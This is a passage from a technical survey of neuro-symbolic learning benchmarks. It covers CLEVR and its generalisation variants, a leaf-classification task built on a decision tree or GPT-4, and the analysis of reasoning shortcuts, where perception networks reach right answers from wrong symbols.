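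NS-CL represents each object as a list of numbers and learns a similar list for each word. The closer an object's list is to the one for "cube", the higher the probability NS-CL assigns to its being a cube. Each operation passes its probabilities to the next. In the example above, "keep the cylinders" might give the large cube, the cylinder and the small cube probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.05, and the next operation would use all three. Ten objects with 96 possible descriptions each allow about 7 × 10¹⁹ readings of a scene, but NS-CL needs only one probability per object at each step. The calculation is differentiable, so the image network can learn directly from wrong answers. The network that translates questions learns by REINFORCE.

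At first, neither network is useful without the other, because training on a wrong program produces the wrong meaning of "red". Mao and colleagues therefore trained in stages, starting with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, then moving to questions about positions, and finally to complex questions. They found this order essential.

Li and colleagues' back-search experiment on CLEVR isolates the step of translating questions into programs. They kept the rest of NS-VQA, including its way of reading scenes, and trained a new question network without showing it any correct programs. Instead, they supplied a dictionary that maps phrases to operations, such as "how many" to counting, and a grammar that allows only programs that can run. The network mainly had to learn how to arrange the operations.

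In the Scallop version, networks predict the objects' properties and positions, another network reads the question, and a 51-line Scallop program carries out the operations. The program also derives "right" from "left" and "in front" from "behind", so the networks only have to learn two of the four spatial relations.

Li and colleagues, who developed Scallop, got their best CLEVR results by taking minimums and maximums of probabilities instead of multiplying and adding them, the same simplification that ISED uses for handwritten formulas. Suppose the question is whether there is a red cube. Object A is red with probability 0.9 and a cube with probability 0.7, while the probabilities for object B are 0.5 and 0.6. The minimums are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and "yes" gets the larger of these, 0.7. Exact inference would give 0.74. The method is crude but fast, taking about 33 minutes for one pass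 through the training data. When they kept the ten most likely proofs instead, the run timed out.

### Near-perfect scores by 2019

Purely neural systems also learned to answer CLEVR questions. FiLM uses the question to compute multipliers and offsets that change how an image network processes the picture. MAC processes the picture in repeated steps, each guided by a different part of the question, and stores the results in a memory. Neither contains an explicit program. TbD has a separate small network for each operation and learned to translate questions into programs by training on all 700,000 correct programs.

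| System | Help in training besides questions and answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.6 |
| FiLM | None | 97.6 |
| MAC | None | 98.9 |
| TbD | 700,000 programs | 99.1 |
| NS-CL | Boxes around objects in 4,000 scenes | 98.9 |
| NS-VQA | Fully labelled objects in 4,000 scenes, 270 programs | 99.8 |
| Back-search | NS-VQA's scene reading, a phrase dictionary and a grammar | 100.0 |

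For the Scallop version, Li and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of NS-VQA and NS-CL.

The human score is based on the majority vote of three crowd workers on each of 5,500 questions. People got at least 95 per cent right on questions about existence and properties, but only about 87 per cent on questions that involved counting or comparing numbers. Most of the systems' lead over people therefore comes from counting.

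By 2019, accuracy on CLEVR did little to distinguish the best systems. MAC and NS-CL had the same score, and the systems above them used more supervision. Johnson and colleagues had warned from the beginning that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", since a system with hand-written knowledge of CLEVR's simple scenes might do well and be useless elsewhere. NS-VQA fits that description fairly closely. Researchers began to compare systems by how much data they needed and how well they handled scenes and questions unlike those in training.

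### Less data and larger scenes

The neuro-symbolic systems had a clear advantage when data was scarce. With a tenth of the training images, NS-CL scored 98.9 per cent, compared with 67.3 for MAC and 54.2 for TbD. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written operations, because NS-CL has to learn only what the words refer to, not how to count or combine two conditions. The image count excludes the 4,000 scenes with bounding boxes used to train NS-CL's detector, but those contain no questions or answers.

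A model can learn to translate questions into programs from surprisingly few examples. NS-VQA scored 74.4 per cent after starting with 90 correct programs, 89.5 per cent with 180 and 99.8 per cent with 270. With too few programs, REINFORCE has too weak a starting point.

When Li and colleagues trained the question network with REINFORCE, it reached 12.5 per cent without their grammar and 96.9 per cent with it, so most of the gain came from ruling out programs that could not run. Back-search raised this to 100.0 per cent. Its lead was larger with a quarter of the data, where it reached 87.3 per cent and REINFORCE reached 67.8 per cent. Searching several steps for a correction helped little here, unlike in handwritten formulas, because many wrong programs can produce a right answer such as "yes", and a longer search finds more of them.

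Mao and colleagues also trained NS-CL and TbD on only scenes with fewer than six objects and questions with short programs. NS-CL then scored 98.9 per cent on similar scenes and questions and 98.8 per cent on the full range, while TbD fell from 98.8 to 91.9 per cent. A later overview, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), describes NS-CL's result as direct generalisation to more complex scenes and questions. That is fair for the scenes, but the networks that translated the questions in both models had already trained on the full data set, including complex questions. The experiment therefore didn't test whether NS-CL could translate longer questions than it had seen.

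Questions that people wrote are much harder. On CLEVR-Humans, which pairs CLEVR pictures with crowd workers' questions, NS-VQA's best score was 67.8 per cent. Some of those questions need operations that aren't on CLEVR's list, such as checking whether all the balls are small.

### CLEVR-CoGenT: new combinations of colour and shape

Johnson and colleagues included a test of generalisation in the original release. In split A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Split B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both. A system is trained on split A and tested on both, so red cubes, for example, appear in the split B test but not in the training data.

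The table shows accuracy in per cent without any training on split B. Apart from NS-CL's, the figures are from Yi and colleagues.

| System | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| NS-VQA, shape network sees only grey-scale images | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| NS-VQA, image network trained on ordinary CLEVR scenes | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| NS-CL, with property networks trained beforehand | 98.8 | 98.9 |

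NS-VQA had the highest score on split A and the lowest on split B. In split A, colour is enough to tell a cube from a cylinder, and the image network learned to use it. On split B, the network therefore labelled red cubes as cylinders, and the program applied correct reasoning steps to mislabelled objects. A correct program doesn't protect against such errors and may make their effects worse, because every later step treats the label "cylinder" as certain.

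Separating the system into parts did make the fault easy to find and repair. Yi and colleagues gave grey-scale images to the network that recognises shapes, and accuracy on B rose to 98.4 per cent with no data from B. That repair depends on a person knowing that colour has nothing to do with shape. Further training on 1,000 labelled images from B alone raised accuracy on B to 98.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on A to 64.9 per cent, presumably because the network had learned the opposite colour rule. Adding images from A to the training data solved this problem.

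NS-CL's score of 98.9 per cent needs a similar caveat, because it comes from a version whose property networks were trained earlier and then kept fixed. Mao and colleagues report that when NS-CL learned its visual concepts directly from split A, it also learned to judge shape by colour.

### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new places

CLOSURE keeps CLEVR's pictures and changes the questions, whereas CoGenT changes the pictures. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, noticed that CLEVR uses phrases like "the same size as the cube" only in certain positions. For instance, they never occur next to "or", although "left of the cube" does. Someone who understands both phrases should understand them in either position.

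They wrote seven tests with such combinations, each with 3,600 questions. The first three columns of results below show the accuracy of systems trained only on CLEVR. For the last two columns, the researchers trained MAC and NS-VQA further on 36 questions and answers from each test, mixed with ordinary CLEVR questions. A "same" phrase is one like "the same size as the cube", and a position phrase is one like "left of the cube".

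| What is new in the question | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | MAC, 36 examples | NS-VQA, 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position phrase inside a "same" phrase | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| "Same" phrase inside a position phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| Comparison with a "same" phrase | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 80.7 | 100.0 |
| Comparison with a "same" and a position phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 83.3 | 99.8 |
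| "Or" with a "same" phrase | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 91.3 | 99.8 |
| "Or" with a "same" and a position phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| "And" with a "same" and a position phrase | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 51.2 |

The questions in the first four rows have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. FiLM and MAC, which were close to perfect on CLEVR, score not far above that on comparisons. NS-VQA does very well on comparisons but worse than MAC on all three tests with "and" or "or". Its operations are fixed and exact, so its errors come from translating questions into programs. The question network was trained on all 700,000 of CLEVR's training programs but still often produced the wrong program. Results on these three tests also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 18 to 28 points.

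A few examples were usually enough to correct NS-VQA's errors, while MAC improved but rarely matched it. The exception is the last row, where the correct program was so improbable under the trained network that REINFORCE never sampled it. When Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct programs for the same 36 examples, NS-VQA reached 100 per cent. MAC, which doesn't need to find a program, reached 93.0 per cent from the answers alone.

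They also tested module networks, which follow an explicit program but use a small neural network for each operation. An established design got only 44.8 per cent on the simpler "or" test, even when given the correct program for every question. Its modules had learned to work only in the arrangements that CLEVR contains. A new design, in which modules pass each other much less information, got 91.5 per cent. So an explicit program is not enough for this kind of generalisation if the system has to learn the operations.

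### CLEVR-Hans: misleading training scenes

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, used CLEVR's software for a different task. There are no questions, and the system has to sort scenes into classes. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, and two of them have a misleading regularity in the training scenes:

| Class | True rule | What is also true in training |
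|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | Nothing |

Each class has 3,000 training scenes and 750 test scenes. The training and validation scenes share regularities that the test scenes lack. A large gap between the validation and test scores shows that a system has relied on the grey cube or the metal sphere.

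An ordinary image network scored 99.6 per cent on validation and 70.3 per cent on the test. A neuro-symbolic system scored 98.6 and 81.7 per cent, so it was also misled, though less badly. Unlike the others, this system had an image network that had already learned CLEVR's properties from labels, but no hand-written rules. A second neural network learned from the class labels how to combine the symbols, and Stammer and colleagues attributed most of the error to this second network. A learner with the true class rules in its program could not make this mistake, so CLEVR-Hans tests learned rules rather than the learned symbols that CoGenT tests.

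The symbols did make it possible to correct the system. Stammer and colleagues computed which properties of which objects had influenced each decision, then penalised the system during training when these differed from the true rule. Test accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Marking the relevant objects in the pictures, the equivalent correction for the image network, raised its accuracy only from 70.3 to 70.8 per cent, because marking the grey cube shows that the object is relevant but cannot show that its colour is irrelevant.

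The corrections in that experiment came from the true class rules, so making them required knowing the answer. A more realistic test used one general instruction, never to rely on the colour grey. The instruction raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but overall accuracy only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent.

### Vision-language models

General models that accept pictures and text can now attempt CLEVR without any training on it. Stein and colleagues had such models list the objects in a scene and used a program to answer the question from that list. The best model beat the best trained system by 15 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, answered by reasoning in words, its accuracy was lower and varied more with question length than when it only listed the objects and the program answered.

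These models are several generations old by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do with a CLEVR scene. The models in the experiment also did only part of the full task, because people had supplied the program. When Stein and colleagues showed ChatGPT a CLEVR question and let it write and run its own code, it wrote an incorrect program.

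## What does leaf classification test?

In leaf classification, the learner has to identify which of 11 plant species a photographed leaf comes from. It is the smallest of the five benchmarks, with 330 photographs for training and 110 for testing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 along with ISED, as an example closer to real use than digits and formulas. The perception model predicts the leaf's margin (its edge), shape and texture from the photograph, and a decision tree uses these features to determine the species. The training data labels each photograph with its species but not with the three features.

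### Where the pictures and the tree come from

The photographs come from *A Database of Leaf Images* (Chouhan, Kaul and colleagues, 2022), which covers about 4,500 healthy and diseased leaves from 12 kinds of plant. The team photographed them at Shri Mata Vaishno Devi University in Katra, India, between March and May 2019. They used one camera in a closed environment, so the pictures probably vary much less than photographs taken outdoors. The benchmark uses about a tenth of the collection and omits one plant, bael.

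Valentin and colleagues credit the images to a different source, a 2021 paper on leaf recognition by Kanda, Xia and Sanusi. This is probably a mix-up. Their data set has the same name, number of species and split as the one Solko-Breslin and colleagues use, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues cite the 2021 paper only for leaf classification in general.

The tree comes from the Landscape Plant Database, a reference work on garden and street plants. The American University of Beirut's *Glossary* for the database defines most of the terms. An "entire" margin has no indentations, an "undulate" one is wavy, a "serrate" one has small sharp teeth, and a "serrulate" one has even finer teeth. An ovate leaf is egg-shaped and broadest below the middle, while an obovate leaf is broadest above it. Texture is "the way that leaf feels when it is touched", which is hard to judge from a photograph.

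### One leaf in the tree

DebugML's *neural programs*, a web post by the developers of ISED, contains the whole tree. The last column below shows how many of the 120 possible feature combinations each rule covers.

| Margin | Shape | Texture | Species | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrate | Any | Any | Basil | 20 |
| Indented | Any | Any | Jatropha | 20 |
| Lobed | Any | Any | Chinar | 20 |
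| Serrulate | Any | Any | Lemon | 20 |
| Entire | Ovate | Any | Pongamia | 4 |
| Entire | Lanceolate | Any | Mango | 4 |
| Entire | Oblong | Any | Jamun | 4 |
| Entire | Obovate | Any | Guava | 4 |
| Entire | Elliptical | Leathery | Alstonia | 1 |
| Entire | Elliptical | Rough | Arjun | 1 |
| Entire | Elliptical | Glossy | Lemon | 1 |
| Entire | Elliptical | Smooth | Pomegranate | 1 |
| Undulate | Elliptical | Any | Arjun | 4 |
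| Undulate | Lanceolate | Any | Mango | 4 |
| Undulate | Any other | Any | Jamun | 12 |

Take a photograph of a lemon leaf, and suppose that a half-trained network outputs these (invented) probabilities:

- Margin: entire 0.6, serrulate 0.3, serrate 0.1.
- Shape: elliptical 0.7, ovate 0.3.
- Texture: glossy 0.5, smooth 0.5.

Two rules lead to lemon. The first requires only a serrulate margin and contributes 0.30. The second requires an entire margin, an elliptical shape and a glossy texture, and contributes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. Lemon therefore gets 0.51, ahead of pomegranate with 0.21, pongamia with 0.18 and basil with 0.10, so the answer is right.

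Training on the label "lemon" then changes the margin prediction. The serrulate rule accounts for 0.30 / 0.51, or 59 per cent, of the probability of the right answer, so the push on "serrulate" is 0.59 − 0.30 = +0.29 and the push on "entire" is 0.41 − 0.60 = −0.19. The network becomes more likely to predict fine teeth on this leaf, whether or not the leaf has any. Stein and colleagues show a leaf that a network trained with Scallop classified as serrulate and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified as entire, and they consider it hard to tell from the picture which is right. Scallop's answer was correct, so by the tree's rules the leaf must have been a lemon leaf.

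The tree also spreads its training signal unevenly. Texture affects the answer in only four of the 120 combinations, and it never matters for seven of the 11 species. A picture of a basil leaf trains the margin prediction but gives no direct signal about shape or texture. If the species are equally common, only about 120 training pictures help train the texture prediction.

### A program that may be wrong

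Unlike the rules of arithmetic, the tree can give a wrong answer even when the leaf's features are read correctly. It classifies a leaf as guava only if the margin is entire and the shape is obovate, so a correct reading of a guava leaf that looks elliptical and smooth leads to pomegranate. Photographs can also distort a leaf's apparent shape. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, a folded leaf looks oblong, but the tree requires "elliptical" to identify its species.

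A trained network can adapt to these faults. Every species has at least one combination of features that leads to it, so a network that recognised the species directly could learn to report such a combination, for example "lobed" for every chinar, or "obovate" and "entire" for every guava. It would get every answer right however badly the tree described the plants. A prompted model has had no chance to learn what to report for each species, which may be one reason the best one in Stein and colleagues' tests got only 51 per cent.

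Without true feature labels, researchers can't use symbol accuracy to measure how far a network has gone in this direction. Labelling the features from the photographs would be difficult, since some of the texture terms overlap. The glossary defines "glossy" as smooth and shiny and "leathery" as shiny and hard, yet the tree uses these words to separate lemon, pomegranate and alstonia. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also shrink the pictures before the network processes them, which may well erase the tiny teeth of a serrulate margin.

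### GPT-4 in place of the tree

In a second version of the task, the program gives GPT-4 a prompt containing the three predicted features and the list of species, and uses GPT-4's reply as the answer. The features are slightly different, with "dentate" in place of "indented" and "medium" in place of "rough".

Solko-Breslin and colleagues created this version to show that ISED can train a network through a non-differentiable program. The results don't include DeepProbLog and Scallop because both need logic rules, which a call to GPT-4 doesn't provide. Using GPT-4 also means that nobody has to write a decision tree, but its botanical knowledge, including any mistakes, becomes part of the program.

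ISED requests the program's output 990,000 times (100 samples for each of 330 pictures, over 30 passes through the data), but there are only 120 different questions. Someone could ask GPT-4 each question once and store the replies in a table, which Scallop and DeepProbLog could then use as 120 ordinary rules. The replies should hardly vary, because GPT-4 was set to choose almost only its most probable words. The GPT-4 version therefore shows which methods accept an arbitrary program, but it doesn't show that exact inference is impossible.

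GPT-4 could also make some species impossible to predict. If it never returned "jamun" for any combination of features, every picture of a jamun leaf would be misclassified, and training could not fix that. If all species were equally common, each one that GPT-4 never returned would lower the highest possible score by about 9 percentage points, so ISED could average 80 per cent with at most two such species.

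### Results from 2024 and 2026

The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The 2024 scores are from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, and the 2026 scores are from Valentin and colleagues, who reran the older methods alongside their own, DPNL. Both teams ran each method ten times. The CTSketch score is from Choi and colleagues, who tested it in 2025.

| Method | Tree, 2024 | Tree, 2026 | GPT-4 version |
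|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL | – | 80.8 | – |
| ISED | 82.3 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Scallop | 81.1 | 77.1 | not possible |
| A-NeSI | 78.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| IndeCateR | 78.7 | – | 69.2 |
| CTSketch | – | – | 74.6 |
| DeepProbLog | 39.7 | 43.3 | not possible |
| NASR | 16.4 | 10.1 | 17.3 |

The table omits REINFORCE because its score on the tree version rose from about 40 to 80 per cent between the two papers.

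On the GPT-4 version, Solko-Breslin and colleagues also compared ISED with two systems that don't use a program. An ordinary network trained to name the species directly scored 3.8 percentage points below ISED, which puts it at about 76 per cent. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to written names and had no training on these leaves, scored 59.8 points below ISED, at about 20 per cent. Guessing would get 9 per cent.

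The ordinary network does much better here than its counterpart in digit addition, which failed completely on longer numbers. Here it has only 11 possible answers to learn and no calculation to do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say that networks that predict the species directly are inaccurate and need more data, but a gap of 3.8 points, or about four test pictures, is weak evidence for that.

Inference is so easy on this task that its difficulty can't explain the differences between the neuro-symbolic methods. DPNL has to consider only 17 cases for exact inference if it fixes the margin first, then the shape, then the texture. Scallop's accuracy was 77.1 per cent when it kept only the most likely proofs and 76.9 per cent when it kept all 120. The approximation cut its running time from about 56 minutes to under 6.

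DeepProbLog also computes exact probabilities, so with the same network and training it should learn what DPNL learns. Its score of 43.3 per cent must come from something else, such as the training settings or the software. The similar score from 2024 doesn't independently confirm it, because Valentin and colleagues ran ISED's published code for all the baselines. DebugML lists 81.13 per cent for DeepProbLog, which is probably a copying error because it is exactly Scallop's score.

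### How much 110 pictures can show

One test picture is worth 0.9 percentage points, so DPNL's lead over ISED in 2026 amounts to about one picture. Whether such a gap means anything depends on how much scores would change with a different set of test pictures. If a system's true accuracy is 80 per cent, the standard error on n randomly chosen pictures is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For n = 110, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, in each direction, so a measured score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72.5 to 87.5 per cent. Most of the scores in the tree columns fall within that range.

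Repeating the training ten times does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same test pictures. If those happen to include unusually many easy leaves, all ten scores will be too high. Repetition does average out differences between training runs, such as the network's random starting weights. Scores for DPNL, ISED and Scallop had standard deviations of about 3 to 4 points between runs in 2026, so these differences make a ten-run average uncertain by only about 1 point.

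Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves, because the methods share a test set. An easy set raises every method's score, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between two scores. That difference depends on the pictures that only one of the two methods gets right. Suppose there are 20 of these, and the first method gets 12 right and the second gets the other 8. The first then leads by 3.6 points, close to DPNL's lead over Scallop. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time.

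DPNL's lead over Scallop is about two and a half times the uncertainty left after averaging ten runs, so it is probably not just chance variation in training. The lead may still be specific to these 110 leaves or to the settings each method used. Scallop's score fell by 4 points between the two papers, more than DPNL's lead.

The large differences still hold. NASR's accuracy is near chance, and DeepProbLog, as these teams ran it, is far behind the leading group. CLIP is clearly worse than a trained system. On the GPT-4 version, ISED's lead of almost 11 points over IndeCateR is probably real, though 110 pictures are barely enough to establish it. It is still unclear how DPNL, ISED and Scallop rank, or whether ISED is better than the network without a program.

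A larger test set would help more than additional runs. About 1,500 pictures would narrow the confidence interval around a score of 80 per cent to 2 points either way. Chouhan and colleagues' collection has roughly 4,000 photographs that the benchmark doesn't use, although some show bael.

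## Does a right answer mean that the right symbols were learned?

The answer depends on the task. In ordinary digit addition, a perception model that gets every training sum right must be classifying the digits correctly, which can be proved in two lines. In leaf classification, a model could name every species correctly while predicting almost arbitrary margins, shapes and textures.

A model can give right answers without learning the right symbols because of reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong readings of the inputs that still give right answers on the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) works out when these shortcuts exist and tests several ways to prevent them.

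### A definition

Write z for the true symbols of an input and α(z) for the symbols that the perception model predicts. The model gets every training answer right if

S(α(z)) = S(z) for every z in the training data,

where S is the program. A perfect reader has α(z) = z and meets this condition. A reasoning shortcut is any other α that meets it. Both have the lowest possible loss, so training on answers can't distinguish them, and more examples of the same kind don't help.

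The definition assumes that the input determines its symbols and that the program computes the right answer from the true symbols. It also distinguishes shortcuts from unfinished training. A half-trained digit reader also predicts wrong digits, but it gets some training sums wrong, so further training can still correct it.

### Why digit addition has no shortcuts

If the task is to add two digits and the same network reads each image separately, then α maps single digits to single digits, and the condition becomes α(a) + α(b) = a + b for every training pair. If all 100 pairs occur in training, they include (d, d) for every digit d. For that pair, the condition gives 2α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d.

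A model also can't get all the sums right by reading different images of the same digit differently. For example, if three images of a 4 occur in all pairings, any two of their readings must add up to 8, so all three must be read as 4.

For longer sums, let e(d) = α(d) − d be the error on digit d. If the answer is right, the errors of the digits in the sum add up to zero, so each training sum gives one linear equation in the ten unknowns e(0) to e(9). With a few dozen random sums, the only solution is normally zero error on every digit. A shortcut therefore doesn't explain why Scallop failed to learn Sum-16 from answers.

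The proof depends on the network reading each image separately. A network that sees both images at once can output any pair of digits with the right total, which allows about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on all pairs of digits and kept only models with nearly perfect likelihood. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models, all of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks, and 82.9 per cent of those trained with Semantic Loss, a method that penalises a network for breaking the rules. When the networks read each digit separately, no shortcuts appeared with any of the three methods.

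### Half the pairs, and every digit wrong

Now train only on sums of one even and one odd digit, such as 2 + 5 or 9 + 4. Let the network read each even digit as one more and each odd digit as one less:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted digit | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose every training pair in a digit-sum task has one even and one odd digit, and the network reads each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It then reads 2 + 5 as 3 + 4, and 9 + 4 as 8 + 5. The two errors cancel in every pair, so answer accuracy is 100 per cent and symbol accuracy is zero. Test data with the same kind of pairs would not reveal the problem. Pairs of two even digits or two odd digits would, because their sums would come out 2 too high or 2 too low, respectively.

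This is the only shortcut in the task. The errors must cancel in every pair, so all even digits have the same error c and all odd digits have the error −c. Any c other than 0 or 1 would push some digit outside the range 0 to 9. A single extra training sum, 2 + 2 = 4, would rule the shortcut out.

### Four factors behind shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the program, the training data, the loss and the design of the network. The digit examples show the effect of the data and the design. The program can allow a shortcut if, for example, it only checks whether two images of a 0 or a 1 show different digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 then still gets every answer right, even if the data contain all four pairs and the network reads each image separately. A loss that depends only on answers is equally low for all readings that give the right answers,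 but an additional term can favour some of them.

In their later overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut isn't a problem for someone who only needs accurate answers that obey the rules, but becomes one when people inspect the symbols or reuse the perception model with another program. Their example is a car that has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights. It correctly stops for both. If the same perception model is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

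### rsbench: tasks with known shortcuts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks and tools for studying the problem. Its arithmetic tasks are restricted digit sums and systems of equations. In the logic tasks, a system evaluates a logical formula whose inputs are images of 0 and 1, or answers questions about patterns of coloured shapes. In the driving tasks, it takes a real or rendered street scene and predicts which of four actions are safe.

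One of the digit tasks, MNIST-Half, has only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network must read 0 and 1 correctly to get the first two right. But it can get the other two right even if it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Another digit task, MNIST-EvenOdd, has 16 pairs of digits. In each pair, the digits are both even or both odd.

Bortolotti and colleagues describe ordinary digit addition as safe if the network reads the images separately and the training data cover every total from 0 to 18. That condition is slightly too weak, because a network could still swap 5 and 6 if the data covered all 19 totals but contained those two digits only in the sum 5 + 6 = 11.

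To measure symbol quality, rsbench compares predicted symbols with the true ones and computes an F1 score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a predicted symbol is right with how many of its true occurrences the network finds. A second measure, collapse, is the share of symbols that the network never uses. A network that uses only four of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.6. Collapse alone can miss a shortcut, since the network in the even-and-odd example uses all ten digits but gets every one wrong.

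The table shows average scores over ten runs. Kand-Logic is the task with coloured shapes, and SDD-OIA is the one with rendered street scenes.

| Task | System | Answer F1 | Symbol F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
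| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the ambulance example on SDD-OIA. With the new rules, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The researchers chose or designed these tasks to have shortcuts, so the results show how bad shortcuts can get but not how common they are.

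### Counting shortcuts before training

Shortcuts depend on the program and the data, so researchers can look for them without training a model. The rsbench tool countrss turns the condition S(α(z)) = S(z) into a logical formula and uses a solver to count the maps that satisfy it. For a program that checks whether three bits are all 1, it finds 6 shortcuts when the data contain every combination. For a program that checks whether the number of 1s is odd, it finds 24 with the same data and 192 with a single training example.

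Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that even deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Checking small tasks is easy in practice. They found 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd and the two listed above in MNIST-Half. Only one of these 37 is one-to-one, meaning that it never maps two different digits to the same one.

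They also asked how many symbols someone would have to fix by hand to remove all the shortcuts. One digit is enough for MNIST-Half, and their procedure needed two for MNIST-EvenOdd. For BDD-OIA, the driving task with real photographs, it needed all 21 symbols. This is probably too pessimistic, since they used only a few artificial examples for the driving tasks, and the full training data would rule out more readings. But fixing a digit in this analysis means fixing how the network reads every image of it, which may take many labelled images.

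### Formulas, families, scenes and leaves

Handwritten formulas are as safe from shortcuts as digit sums if the network reads each image separately. The short formulas in the training data determine both the digits and the operators, but longer ones would be enough on their own. For example, if the network read every plus in 9 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 17 as a minus or division sign, no four digits could give more than 9, and if it read every plus as a multiplication sign, none could give 17, which is a prime larger than any digit. So the network must read the plus correctly, and other sums then determine the digits as before. Dolphin's symbol accuracy of 22.7 per cent on formulas of exactly seven symbols was therefore a failure of training rather than a shortcut.

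In CLUTRR, a system can more easily reach right answers with wrong symbols. The gender of a person in the middle of a chain usually doesn't affect the answer. A daughter's son and a son's son are both grandsons, so a system can misread "daughter" as "son" there and still be right. If it always made that mistake, it would get other answers wrong, because a father's daughter is a sister and a father's son is a brother. But a network that reads whole sentences can make different mistakes in different contexts, and Mohsenvand's system learned to invent relations that happened to lead to right answers.

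In CLEVR, many answers name a property. If the answer to "What color is the cube?" is "brown", it works as a label for that cube's colour, so a network that consistently swapped brown and red would get the question wrong. CLE4EVR, a related task in rsbench, asks only whether two objects have the same colour and shape, so renaming all the colours would not change any answer. Even in ordinary CLEVR, a right answer doesn't show that the network correctly identified objects the question doesn't involve. Stein and colleagues show a scene in which Scallop's network mistook a large blue sphere for a small one, but the answer was still right because the program didn't use that sphere.

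In CLEVR-CoGenT, a network trained on labelled objects used colour to tell cubes from cylinders. Its symbols were correct on the training scenes and became wrong only when the colours changed. This differs from a reasoning shortcut, which gives wrong symbols on the training data too.

The leaf task has by far the weakest link between correct answers and correct symbols. A network that recognises the species can get every answer right by outputting one fixed combination of features for each, and the decision tree allows about 1.7 billion ways to assign these combinations.

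### When the program forces a wrong reading

Some right answers come from wrong symbols because the program itself is faulty. The true symbols then lead to a wrong answer or to none, so the network has to misread the input to get the right answer. This differs from a shortcut, where the true symbols also lead to the right answer and the network could have learned them without losing accuracy.

Stein and colleagues discuss a CLUTRR story in which Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the correct relations, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop's network added the false statement that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then gave the right answer. The leaf tree causes the same problem when a guava leaf looks elliptical.

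The remedy depends on whether the network has learned a shortcut or the program is faulty. Training on labelled symbols can remove a shortcut without making the answers worse. If the program is faulty, training on them pushes the network towards correct readings from which the program computes wrong answers, so somebody has to correct the program first.

### Scallop's symbols where Gemini failed

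Stein and colleagues call both problems "symbol hallucination". To measure it, they examined the test examples that Scallop answered correctly but Gemini, prompted to read the symbols for a program, answered incorrectly. Scallop had found the correct symbols in none of these examples on CLUTRR, 14 per cent on CLEVR and 16 per cent on leaf classification, where people judged the symbols because labels were missing. They conclude that Scallop's advantage in these examples comes overwhelmingly from wrong symbols that happen to produce right answers.

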